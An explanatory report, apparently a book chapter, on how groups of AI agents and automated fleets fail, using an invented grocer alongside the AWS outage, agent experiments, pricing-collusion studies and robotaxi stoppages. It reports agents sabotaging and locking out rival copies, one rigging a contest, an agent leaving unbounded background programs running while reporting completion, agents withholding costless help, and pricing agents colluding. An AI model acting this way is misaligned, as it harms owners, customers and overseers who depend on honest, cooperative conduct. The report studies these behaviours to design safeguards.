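Programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but most of the outage came afterward.

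EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that has to renew its claim on each physical machine every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so claims had been expiring since the outage began. When the database returned, the program tried to renew so many claims that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again, much as in a retry storm. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, and by 5:28 am the program had recovered its claims.

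New servers could now start, but the system that configures their network connections had a backlog too. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, put new servers into service before their connections were ready. Health checks alternately failed and passed, and the load balancers kept removing working capacity. Engineers turned off some of these automatic removals at 9:36 am. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 pm, although a few data-analysis systems did not recover until the next morning.

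A smaller failure at Amazon resembles the wrong stock count. The company's support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had built it to bypass the account-data system if that system didn't respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The Planner, the Enactors and the other systems in this chain were conventional programs, not AI agents, so the outage does not show how often agents make mistakes. However, errors can spread between agents in the same way. Automatic safeguards can cause harm when they act on wrong information, as both the clean-up and the health checks did. Repairing the original fault also does not clear the queues or reverse the decisions it caused. An agent's errors may be harder to fix because they can be intermittent. Amazon could trace the outage to a defect in its code, whereas an agent might misread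 one delivery note and read the next ten correctly.

### Lying informants and split facts

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents notice false information from others. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on conditions it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted informants, each of which reported on part of the situation, such as the speed of a particular route. One informant lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

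As the lies became more frequent, Claude Sonnet models chose routes less accurately, falling to 62%. Mythos 5, a stronger Claude model, stayed near 85%. This is encouraging, but the result depends on having reports to compare. The grocer has only one record of how much oat milk is on the shelf, so a stronger model reading only that record would have nothing to check it against.

A second experiment tested whether a group would use relevant information that only one member had. Anthropic divided the facts about two options, such as two possible investments, among four agents. The facts they had in common favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts showing that the other was better. The agents discussed the options and then voted. In 400 runs per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the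 time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

At the grocer, the robot-dispatch agent would have the decisive evidence that picks are failing, while the other agents would all have evidence of a surplus. Telling every agent to be more sceptical would not solve this, because an agent that is quicker to doubt a dishonest agent may also be quicker to doubt the only one that is right. Anthropic makes the same point. The grocer could instead rank evidence by its origin, so that a failed pick at the shelf outweighs any number of agents repeating the stock record.

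### Two agents that kept replying

Agents can also keep each other working without passing on a false fact. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts, chat access and computers, and let 20 researchers probe them for two weeks in February 2026. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour, during which they designed a coordination protocol, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

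An earlier version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) described the loop as lasting at least nine days and using about 60,000 tokens. The one-hour figure is more reliable because the revised text gives a date and links to the logs, and the project's *Suggestions* page lists corrections found by checking the paper against those logs.

Programs that agents leave running may be a bigger concern than an hour of chat. When a researcher asked an agent called Ash to update a file and monitor whether it became outdated, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. The confusion took about six minutes to resolve.

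A similar mistake could make the oat milk count seem confirmed. The restocking agent asks the stock agent about the 480 cartons, the stock agent repeats the figure from the record, and the restocking agent counts the reply as a second source. If each reply also ends with a question, the exchange may never finish. The messaging software should attach the original source to each message and limit the number of replies on one subject. After ten replies, for example, it could stop the exchange and alert staff.

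### Orders that swing more at every step

In supply chains, decisions can become more extreme as they pass from company to company, even when every record is accurate. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Beer Game, a teaching exercise. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players often forget goods already on the way and order them again. A small change in sales can then cause large swings at the factory, known as the bullwhip effect.

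The researchers gave each role to a language-model agent and ran the same 25-week game 30 times. Orders varied slightly between runs at the retailer and much more at the distributor and the factory, and the differences grew over time. Orders still varied when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the variation must have come from the agents' own decisions. With a small model, Qwen-3 4B, the worst total cost was 2,847 and the average was 1,585, which was 77% lower than the average for student teams.

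Other studies also found that agents amplify swings in orders, but how severe this seems depends on what the agents are compared with. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), the variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, but agents' orders were much steadier than those of human players in earlier research. *MANGO Arena* (2026) compared agents with a standard ordering formula. At the retailer, the variance of agents' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for the formula. Much of this came from agents combining their needs into large orders, although the game charged no fixed fee per order. They still met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. Agents may therefore make orders steadier when they replace people, but less steady when they replace a good formula.

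At the grocer, the swing could begin when someone corrects the oat milk count. The restocking agent now finds an empty shelf and 82 missing cartons, and orders 160. Delivery takes three days. If the agent ignores what is already on order, it finds the same shortage on each of the next two days and orders another 160 each time. The grocer then receives 480 cartons, the same number as in the original mistake. This oversight is plausible because *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier research in which language-model agents failed to count all the goods in transit.

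Sharing more data helps only up to a point. When Long and colleagues told every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. When they added five weeks of history and an analysis, the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

Training had a larger effect, but whether it helped depended on what the agents learned from. Training one shared model on experience from all four roles cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs gave worse results than no training. The grocer might see the same problem if it improved its restocking, pricing and stock agents separately, each against its own target.

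### Labels, counts and circuit breakers

A provenance label records where a value came from, when, and which other values it depends on. The oat milk label would show that the stock agent took 480 from a delivery note at 9:10 and that nobody had counted the cartons. The discount and the cancelled supplier order would both link back to that entry, so a manager could see that they rest on the same unverified number. After correcting the count, staff could follow the links to find every decision that needs reversing.

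The database should create the labels, because an agent might omit a source or invent one. Labels show only where a number came from, so the grocer also needs a way to check whether it is right.

Reconciliation compares the record with a physical count. If the invented grocer stocks 20,000 products and each takes two minutes to count, a full count takes 667 hours. Staff could start with products that have had a failed pick or a sudden jump in recorded stock. They would also need to allow for goods in transit. If someone counts 42 cartons while robots are carrying six more to the packing stations, and the system then deducts those six from the 42, the count creates an error.

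A circuit breaker is software that blocks a type of action when a warning sign passes a set limit. After a while, it allows a few trial actions and removes the block if they succeed. At the grocer, two failed picks could halt oat milk sales and freeze the price until someone counts the shelf. The breaker should cover only oat milk, because if it covered every product, a single misread note would stop all sales.

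A fixed cap is simpler, and some evidence supports it. When Long and colleagues limited agents' total spending to twice total customer demand, the average cost with the untrained Qwen model fell by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. After the outage, AWS said it was adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer could remove when health checks failed.

Limits on order size are difficult to set because a loose one stops few mistaken orders, while a tight one may keep the grocer from buying enough ice cream for a heatwave. The software should therefore send unusually large orders to a person for approval instead of rejecting them. It also needs a fallback for when nobody answers, such as repeating last week's order.

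### When a reviewing agent helps

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a second agent review the first one's work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They report "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately with nobody checking their answers, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked their work.

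These figures are easy to misread. They estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' activity, and don't mean that one error became 17. The agents in the unchecked teams also never exchanged messages, so they couldn't pass errors to each other. The share of tasks that failed is a clearer measure:

| Structure | Tasks failed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
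| Single agent | 53% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, no checking | 63% | 11.4 |
| Team with a checking coordinator | 54% | 27.7 |

On average, the coordinator removed most of the disadvantage of an unchecked team, but the team still did no better than a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents in financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question at the same time, but 50% lower in a planning task where each step depended on the last.

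A reviewer may also agree for the wrong reason. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But they had checked the claim by asking the chat account, and an impostor would have given the same reassurance.

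Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this either. Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 times, then 100 times, and used the most common answer. Orders still swung widely because the model kept making the same kind of mistake.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the stock agent's errors when the two agents' mistakes are independent, so 20% get through. If the two share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the reviewer misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 60% get through. Using a different model for the reviewer may reduce the overlap, but giving it different evidence is more dependable. A reviewer that sees only the stock record has no reason to question 480 cartons, but a photograph of the delivery would let it see that there were four cases.

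The reviewer should also record its own count before it sees the stock agent's answer, so that it has less opportunity to just agree. For a routine delivery, the grocer may not need a reviewing agent. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the delivery note with the purchase order and hold the entry if the note lists 40 cases and the order lists four.

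## Agents with conflicting instructions or different owners

Agents with conflicting instructions can work against each other even when every record is accurate. Suppose the invented grocer's sales manager tells the delivery-slot agent to fill every slot, and the warehouse manager tells the robot-dispatch agent to keep no more than 120 robots on the floor. The six o'clock slot has 300 places across all vans, but 120 robots can fetch the goods for only 240 orders in time. The slot agent sells all 300 places, and the dispatch agent holds back 60 orders to stay within its limit. At four o'clock, the ordering system cancels those 60 orders, and the slot agent sells the freed places to new shoppers. The dispatch agent then holds back the new orders too.

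Neither agent is malfunctioning. The slot agent can report that every slot is full, and the traffic agent can report that the floor never held more than 120 robots. The cycle resembles the livelock between two robots that keep reversing and meeting again, but better timing won't end it. Someone has to decide which instruction takes priority. If the traffic limit does, the slot agent should stop selling at 240 orders.

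### Three agents rewriting one program

Anthropic tested what agents do when nobody has resolved a conflict between their instructions. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the three agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the machine and disguised their own software. Some runs ended when one agent forced the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. In other runs, the conflict was never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus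 4.6, ended with one agent forcing the others out or were never resolved.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. If the grocer's dispatch agent locked out the slot agent for twenty minutes, the grocer would lose twenty minutes of sales even if the two agents later agreed to a truce.

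A truce may also ignore what the owners asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one, the agent using Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The grocer's two agents might settle on 150 robots, a limit that neither manager had approved. In many of the successful truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene, which would be much better for the grocer.

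Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but designed the tasks so that only one agent could succeed. The results therefore show how agents handle a conflict, but are weak evidence of how often conflicts arise. The agents also had enough control over the machine to lock each other out, which is more control than the grocer's agents need.

### Problems that every agent leaves to another

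Agents that share a goal can still fail if each leaves a problem for the others to solve. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,080 per patient, before counting the cost of any other patients.

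With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

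The researchers used another model to analyse the agents' transcripts and find out why the teams did worse. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. For news articles, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Even the 84% is an association, because the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them.

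The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how much each raised the share of sepsis cases caught above that of an ordinary team, averaged across models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, possibly due to chance |
| Written safety requirements | 15 |
| One programmer in charge of safety | 26 |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

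The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either. Combining a lead with written requirements helped most reliably, although Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

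Safety involved a tradeoff in these tests, because catching more cases meant treating more patients. A safety lead at the grocer would likewise turn away some orders. The agents could also fail to take responsibility for the missing allergen entry that leads to an unsafe substitution. The stock agent might notice that the entry is missing but not fix it because product descriptions aren't its job. The grocer could make the customer-order agent responsible for allergens and let it block any product with a missing entry.

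### One agent for each person or one for everyone

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all worked for the same owner. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of agents that each served a different person but had to share a resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios, usually run 20 times each. In one scenario, four colleagues shared a $92 budget for a dinner order. One of them had coeliac disease and had asked for two plain gluten-free side dishes so that the others could spend more. An order that respected this request cost $91.90.

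The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other. For the first two tasks, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. For group orders, it is how often the agents respected one person's special request.

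| Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent each | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority, which raised the score to about 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | Explicit booking rules, which raised the score to 95% |
| Group meals and lodging | 88% | 44% | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

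Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, scoring 75% and 37% on group orders. With the computing budget, many agents in larger groups never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

In the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message each other did better than teams whose agents could, by 81% to 70%, because the agents already shared patient notes. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end. Teams improved most when given a set of rules that included not sending urgent patients elsewhere and booking before the call ended.

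Group orders, by contrast, often failed because the agent placing the order checked out before a special request reached it. The request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed orders. Letting only a team lead check out worked no better than retrying. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were retried without this block. The invented grocer's ordering page could apply the same rule to the assistants of four flatmates sharing a basket.

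These scores favour whoever completes the most valuable work, which people don't always consider fair. The researchers also told the team lead to put the budget where it would do the most good, but told the coordinator to "do your best for everyone". The lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, perhaps partly because its instruction was clearer.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

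Competition for a budget explains some failures to cooperate, but agents have also refused to help when they would have lost nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) split 100 pieces of information among ten agents. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. An agent that shared a piece kept its own copy and paid nothing. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

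A simple program that always asked for what it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and teams running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while o3-mini, a less capable model, reached 50%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the simple program's total, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, the total was only 15%. In a private note, one o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

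Part of the drop may come from the test itself. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but it reached only 17% of the maximum when software made the requests, possibly because the extra messages overwhelmed it. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

The best remedy depended on the model. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared raised o3 from 17% to about 49% of the maximum. Spelling out the steps of asking, answering and submitting nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped some models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

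The grocer could create the same problem by judging its stock agent only on accurate counts. The stock agent would then gain nothing from telling the dispatch agent that a delivery lorry is late.

### Rival sellers and high prices

A grocer wants its own agents to help each other, but shoppers are harmed if its pricing agent cooperates with a rival's. Anderson describes this tension in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Training agents to work together may make them more likely to collude, while training them to resist others may cause more conflict.

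Economists study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and buyers favour the cheapest. If the goods are identical, a seller can win every customer by charging a penny less than its rivals, so in a single round competition pushes prices down towards cost. Repeated rounds change the calculation. Suppose n sellers charge a high price and split a total profit of P each round, and the chance of another round is always d. A seller that keeps its price high can expect a total of

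(P/n) / (1 − d)

A seller that undercuts the others earns almost P once and then nothing, because its rivals cut their prices to cost. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

For high prices to last without any messages between sellers, the chance of another round has to be at least 50% with two sellers and 87.5% with eight. Grocers that change prices every day are almost certain to compete again, so their prices can stay high. These thresholds don't explain how sellers settle on the same high price to begin with.

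Anthropic ran a version of this game with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public list, when they could not communicate directly. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since competition also pushes identical goods towards one price. The important measure is how far prices stay above the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no figure for it.

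In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two identical agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase was 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. The increase was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five.

Using models from different companies isn't a dependable safeguard against collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers on cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over normal competition. With Gemini they captured 72%, with DeepSeek 24%, and with GPT none, because GPT's prices drifted too high even for a monopoly. Some mixed markets produced more collusion than the single-model markets of the models in them.

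How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every round using a full history that included rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered most.

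These games are weak evidence about hotel or airline prices. Rooms and seats differ in quality. They are also worthless once the night or flight has passed, so a hotel with 40 empty rooms this evening has a strong reason to cut its price. Demand changes daily too, and a seller may not be able to tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have stayed away.

Evidence from real markets involves older software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. According to the Federal Register (1994), the US government accused eight airlines of using a shared computer listing of fares to propose and negotiate price rises. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) put the alleged overcharge at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The settlement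 stopped the airlines from listing new fares that customers couldn't yet buy, the Roanoke Times reported, while American Airlines maintained that the practice had benefited travellers. People ran those airlines, but the case suggests how sellers could negotiate through a public list.

In July 2026, a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit over pricing software at Atlantic City casino-hotels to continue. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs accuse competing hotels of giving private data to the same software company and usually following its price recommendations. These are still only allegations, and the court didn't decide whether they were true or whether the conduct was illegal. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

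### Priorities, protocols and incentives

The grocer should start by ranking the goals of its own agents. Staff safety could come first, then orders already sold, then new orders, then shelf refills. Such a ranking can help a lot. In Paliskara and colleagues' software queue, Opus 5 teams that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. But a fixed ranking can cause trouble in situations its author didn't foresee. If refills always come last, the shelves may be empty by evening, and then the orders fail too. A named manager should be responsible for the ranking and able to change it.

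A shared protocol turns the ranking into steps. For example, it could require the slot agent to ask how many orders the warehouse can handle, and the dispatch agent to answer with a number, before any slot opens. Protocols can also help agents that have no leader. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents running on one model completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs, and 7.25 when each had a different number to help them avoid identical choices. Agents on a second model also improved, but those on a third made the same choice every time.

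Changing the agents' targets can remove a conflict. If the grocer judged the slot and dispatch agents on orders delivered on time, neither would gain from selling 60 places that the warehouse couldn't serve. Rewards for individual actions are riskier. When Yadav and colleagues rewarded agents for sharing information, some started sending information nobody had asked for. The researchers' software ignored duplicates, but the grocer's agents might bury a useful warning under hundreds of routine messages.

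Incentives matter more for customers' assistants, because the grocer can't rewrite their instructions. The grocer could give an assistant an earlier place on the waiting list for releasing holds it doesn't need.

### When the coordinator fails

A coordinator can weigh all the requests together, and staff know where to look when a decision goes wrong. The main objection is that it is a single point of failure. If it stops, all six of the grocer's agents may have to wait. If it misreads the limit of 120 robots as 210, every agent follows the same wrong plan.

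Appointing a leader doesn't guarantee that agents will coordinate. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, making one of them chief executive had little effect, and the games were poor under every arrangement. A coordinator can also become a bottleneck, as Cursor found with its integrator role.

Shoppers also have reason to object to a coordinator run by the grocer. It would need data on their schedules and how much they would pay for a convenient slot, and it might use that data to raise prices. An independent coordinator would avoid this conflict of interest, but someone would have to pay for it and both sides would have to trust it.

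The grocer can depend less on a coordinator by having the coordinator set hourly allocations and leaving individual commands to ordinary software. Each allocation would last the hour even if the coordinator stopped. If no new allocation arrived, the agents would switch to fixed shares, such as 80 robots for orders and 40 for refills. Fixed shares would waste some capacity but keep the warehouse running.

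A standby coordinator shortens the interruption, but if it takes over when the first coordinator is only slow, the agents may again receive conflicting plans. The database should therefore give a permit to one coordinator at a time and reject allocations from any other. The permit expires after a few minutes unless the coordinator renews it. The standby has to wait for it to expire, so the grocer runs on the old plan for those few minutes.

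## Fleet-wide stops and the people who must respond

Fixed shares would keep the hypothetical grocer's warehouse running if its coordinator stopped. But all 200 robots rely on the same wireless network, map and cloud service, which runs the fleet manager. If any of these fails, every robot may stop at once, and the grocer depends on the few people on duty to respond.

### Why 200 robots are not 200 safeguards

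A common-cause failure occurs when several units fail at once because they share a model, service, map or other dependency. If each robot in a fleet of 200 instead breaks down independently in 1% of hours, an average of two stop in any hour, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same hour is about 1 in 25,000.

Now suppose the cloud service also fails in one hour out of every thousand. Each robot then stops in about 1.1% of hours, barely more than before, but the whole fleet stops together for about nine hours a year. A supplier could accurately quote the reliability of a single robot without revealing this risk to the grocer.

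Shared parts also weaken safeguards that rely on a second check. Two robots that run the same model may overlook the same obstacle, and a reviewing agent can miss the same problems as the stock agent.

The grocer can reduce some of this dependence. Each robot can carry its own copy of the map, and technicians can install an update on 20 robots before the other 180. Two wireless networks would also help, but not if both lose power in the same blackout.

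### The Wuhan outage

Many driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said that nobody was injured. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 vehicles had stopped, Reuters (2026) reported.

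Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and his calls to customer service went unanswered. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, so the lack of injuries may have been partly luck.

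Baidu had not disclosed the cause of the stoppage or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. If he is right, each car may still have been able to drive itself to the roadside. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published 100 days later, states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with the cloud, but it names no source.

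China then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that some cities began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

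Apollo Go has returned to Wuhan gradually. In August, users in one outer district completed trips, while users in another could place orders but found no cars. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the company was running road tests in one district to prepare for resuming commercial service in batches.

A new national standard addresses the kind of failure that Zhu suspects. It sets out when and how an automated vehicle must carry out a "minimal risk strategy", and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reported that a near-final draft required vehicles to rely on their own systems when remote help fails. Regulators had started work on the standard in 2025, so it was not simply a response to the Wuhan incident.

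### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. According to Waymo, the cars could still send requests for help, but staff couldn't answer them fast enough.

Waymo (2026) explained what happened in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. These requests surged at about 5 pm, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

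The delays affected emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm and encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire that other firefighters had already reached.

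Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and said that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops unrelated to dark signals. The percentage doesn't reflect how long the cars blocked the road, so a car that drove on after 40 minutes would count as a success. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The authority refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

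The power cut increased the need for help and made it harder to provide. It darkened traffic signals, which prompted the cars to request help. It also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 pm. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, while some of them were on hold with Waymo.

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. SFCTA reports that the company has increased training for hotline staff and now ranks problems by urgency.

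Later events have tested other parts of Waymo's planning. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and paused the service when streets flooded, but two cars still got into trouble (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Neither event involved a surge of questions about dark signals, so they provide little evidence of whether the changes made after the blackout work.

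### Three people and 200 robots

Suppose all 200 of the grocer's robots stop at once and each needs one minute of help. With three people on duty, the last robot waits about

200 × 1 / 3 ≈ 67 minutes

On a normal day with 100 requests an hour, the same team has 100 minutes of work each hour and 180 minutes of staff time to do it. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 13 seconds by standard queueing formulas. A manager who looked only at normal days might conclude that three people were too many.

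Freeing every robot within five minutes would take 40 people, and the grocer is unlikely to pay 40 people to wait for a rare failure. It can reduce the number of requests instead. Suppose a broken lift stops the fleet, and one notice that reads "lift closed, use the ramp" lets 180 robots continue without help. The team can then free the other 20 in about seven minutes. Waymo's blackout marking works similarly. A wrong notice could misdirect 180 robots at once, so a second person should confirm each notice, and each robot should still check its path with its own sensors.

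The order in which staff respond to stopped robots also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also suspected, without inside knowledge, that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. If a robot blocks the mouth of an aisle with three others behind it, helping those three first wastes three minutes. The grocer's software should put robots that block exits first, then robots that block others, and only then sort by waiting time.

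Emergency services need a separate line with its own staff. San Francisco had hotline problems before December. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text.

Robotics experts Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The staffing calculation supports their proposal, because doubling the fleet doubles the longest wait unless the company also adds staff or cuts requests. Cummings also wants backup teams of remote operators for catastrophic failures.

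### How many robots one person can supervise

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance*. This staffing ratio doesn't establish how many vehicles one person can handle safely. The assistants also answer questions rather than watch each vehicle continuously.

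The fleet's 400,000 rides a week average about 34 an hour for each assistant. If every ride needed one minute of help, assistants would be busy for just over half of each hour. The real workload is unknown because Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often people assist their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

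Researchers who study human control of robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. A simple estimate is

fan-out = time a robot works alone / time a person spends helping it + 1

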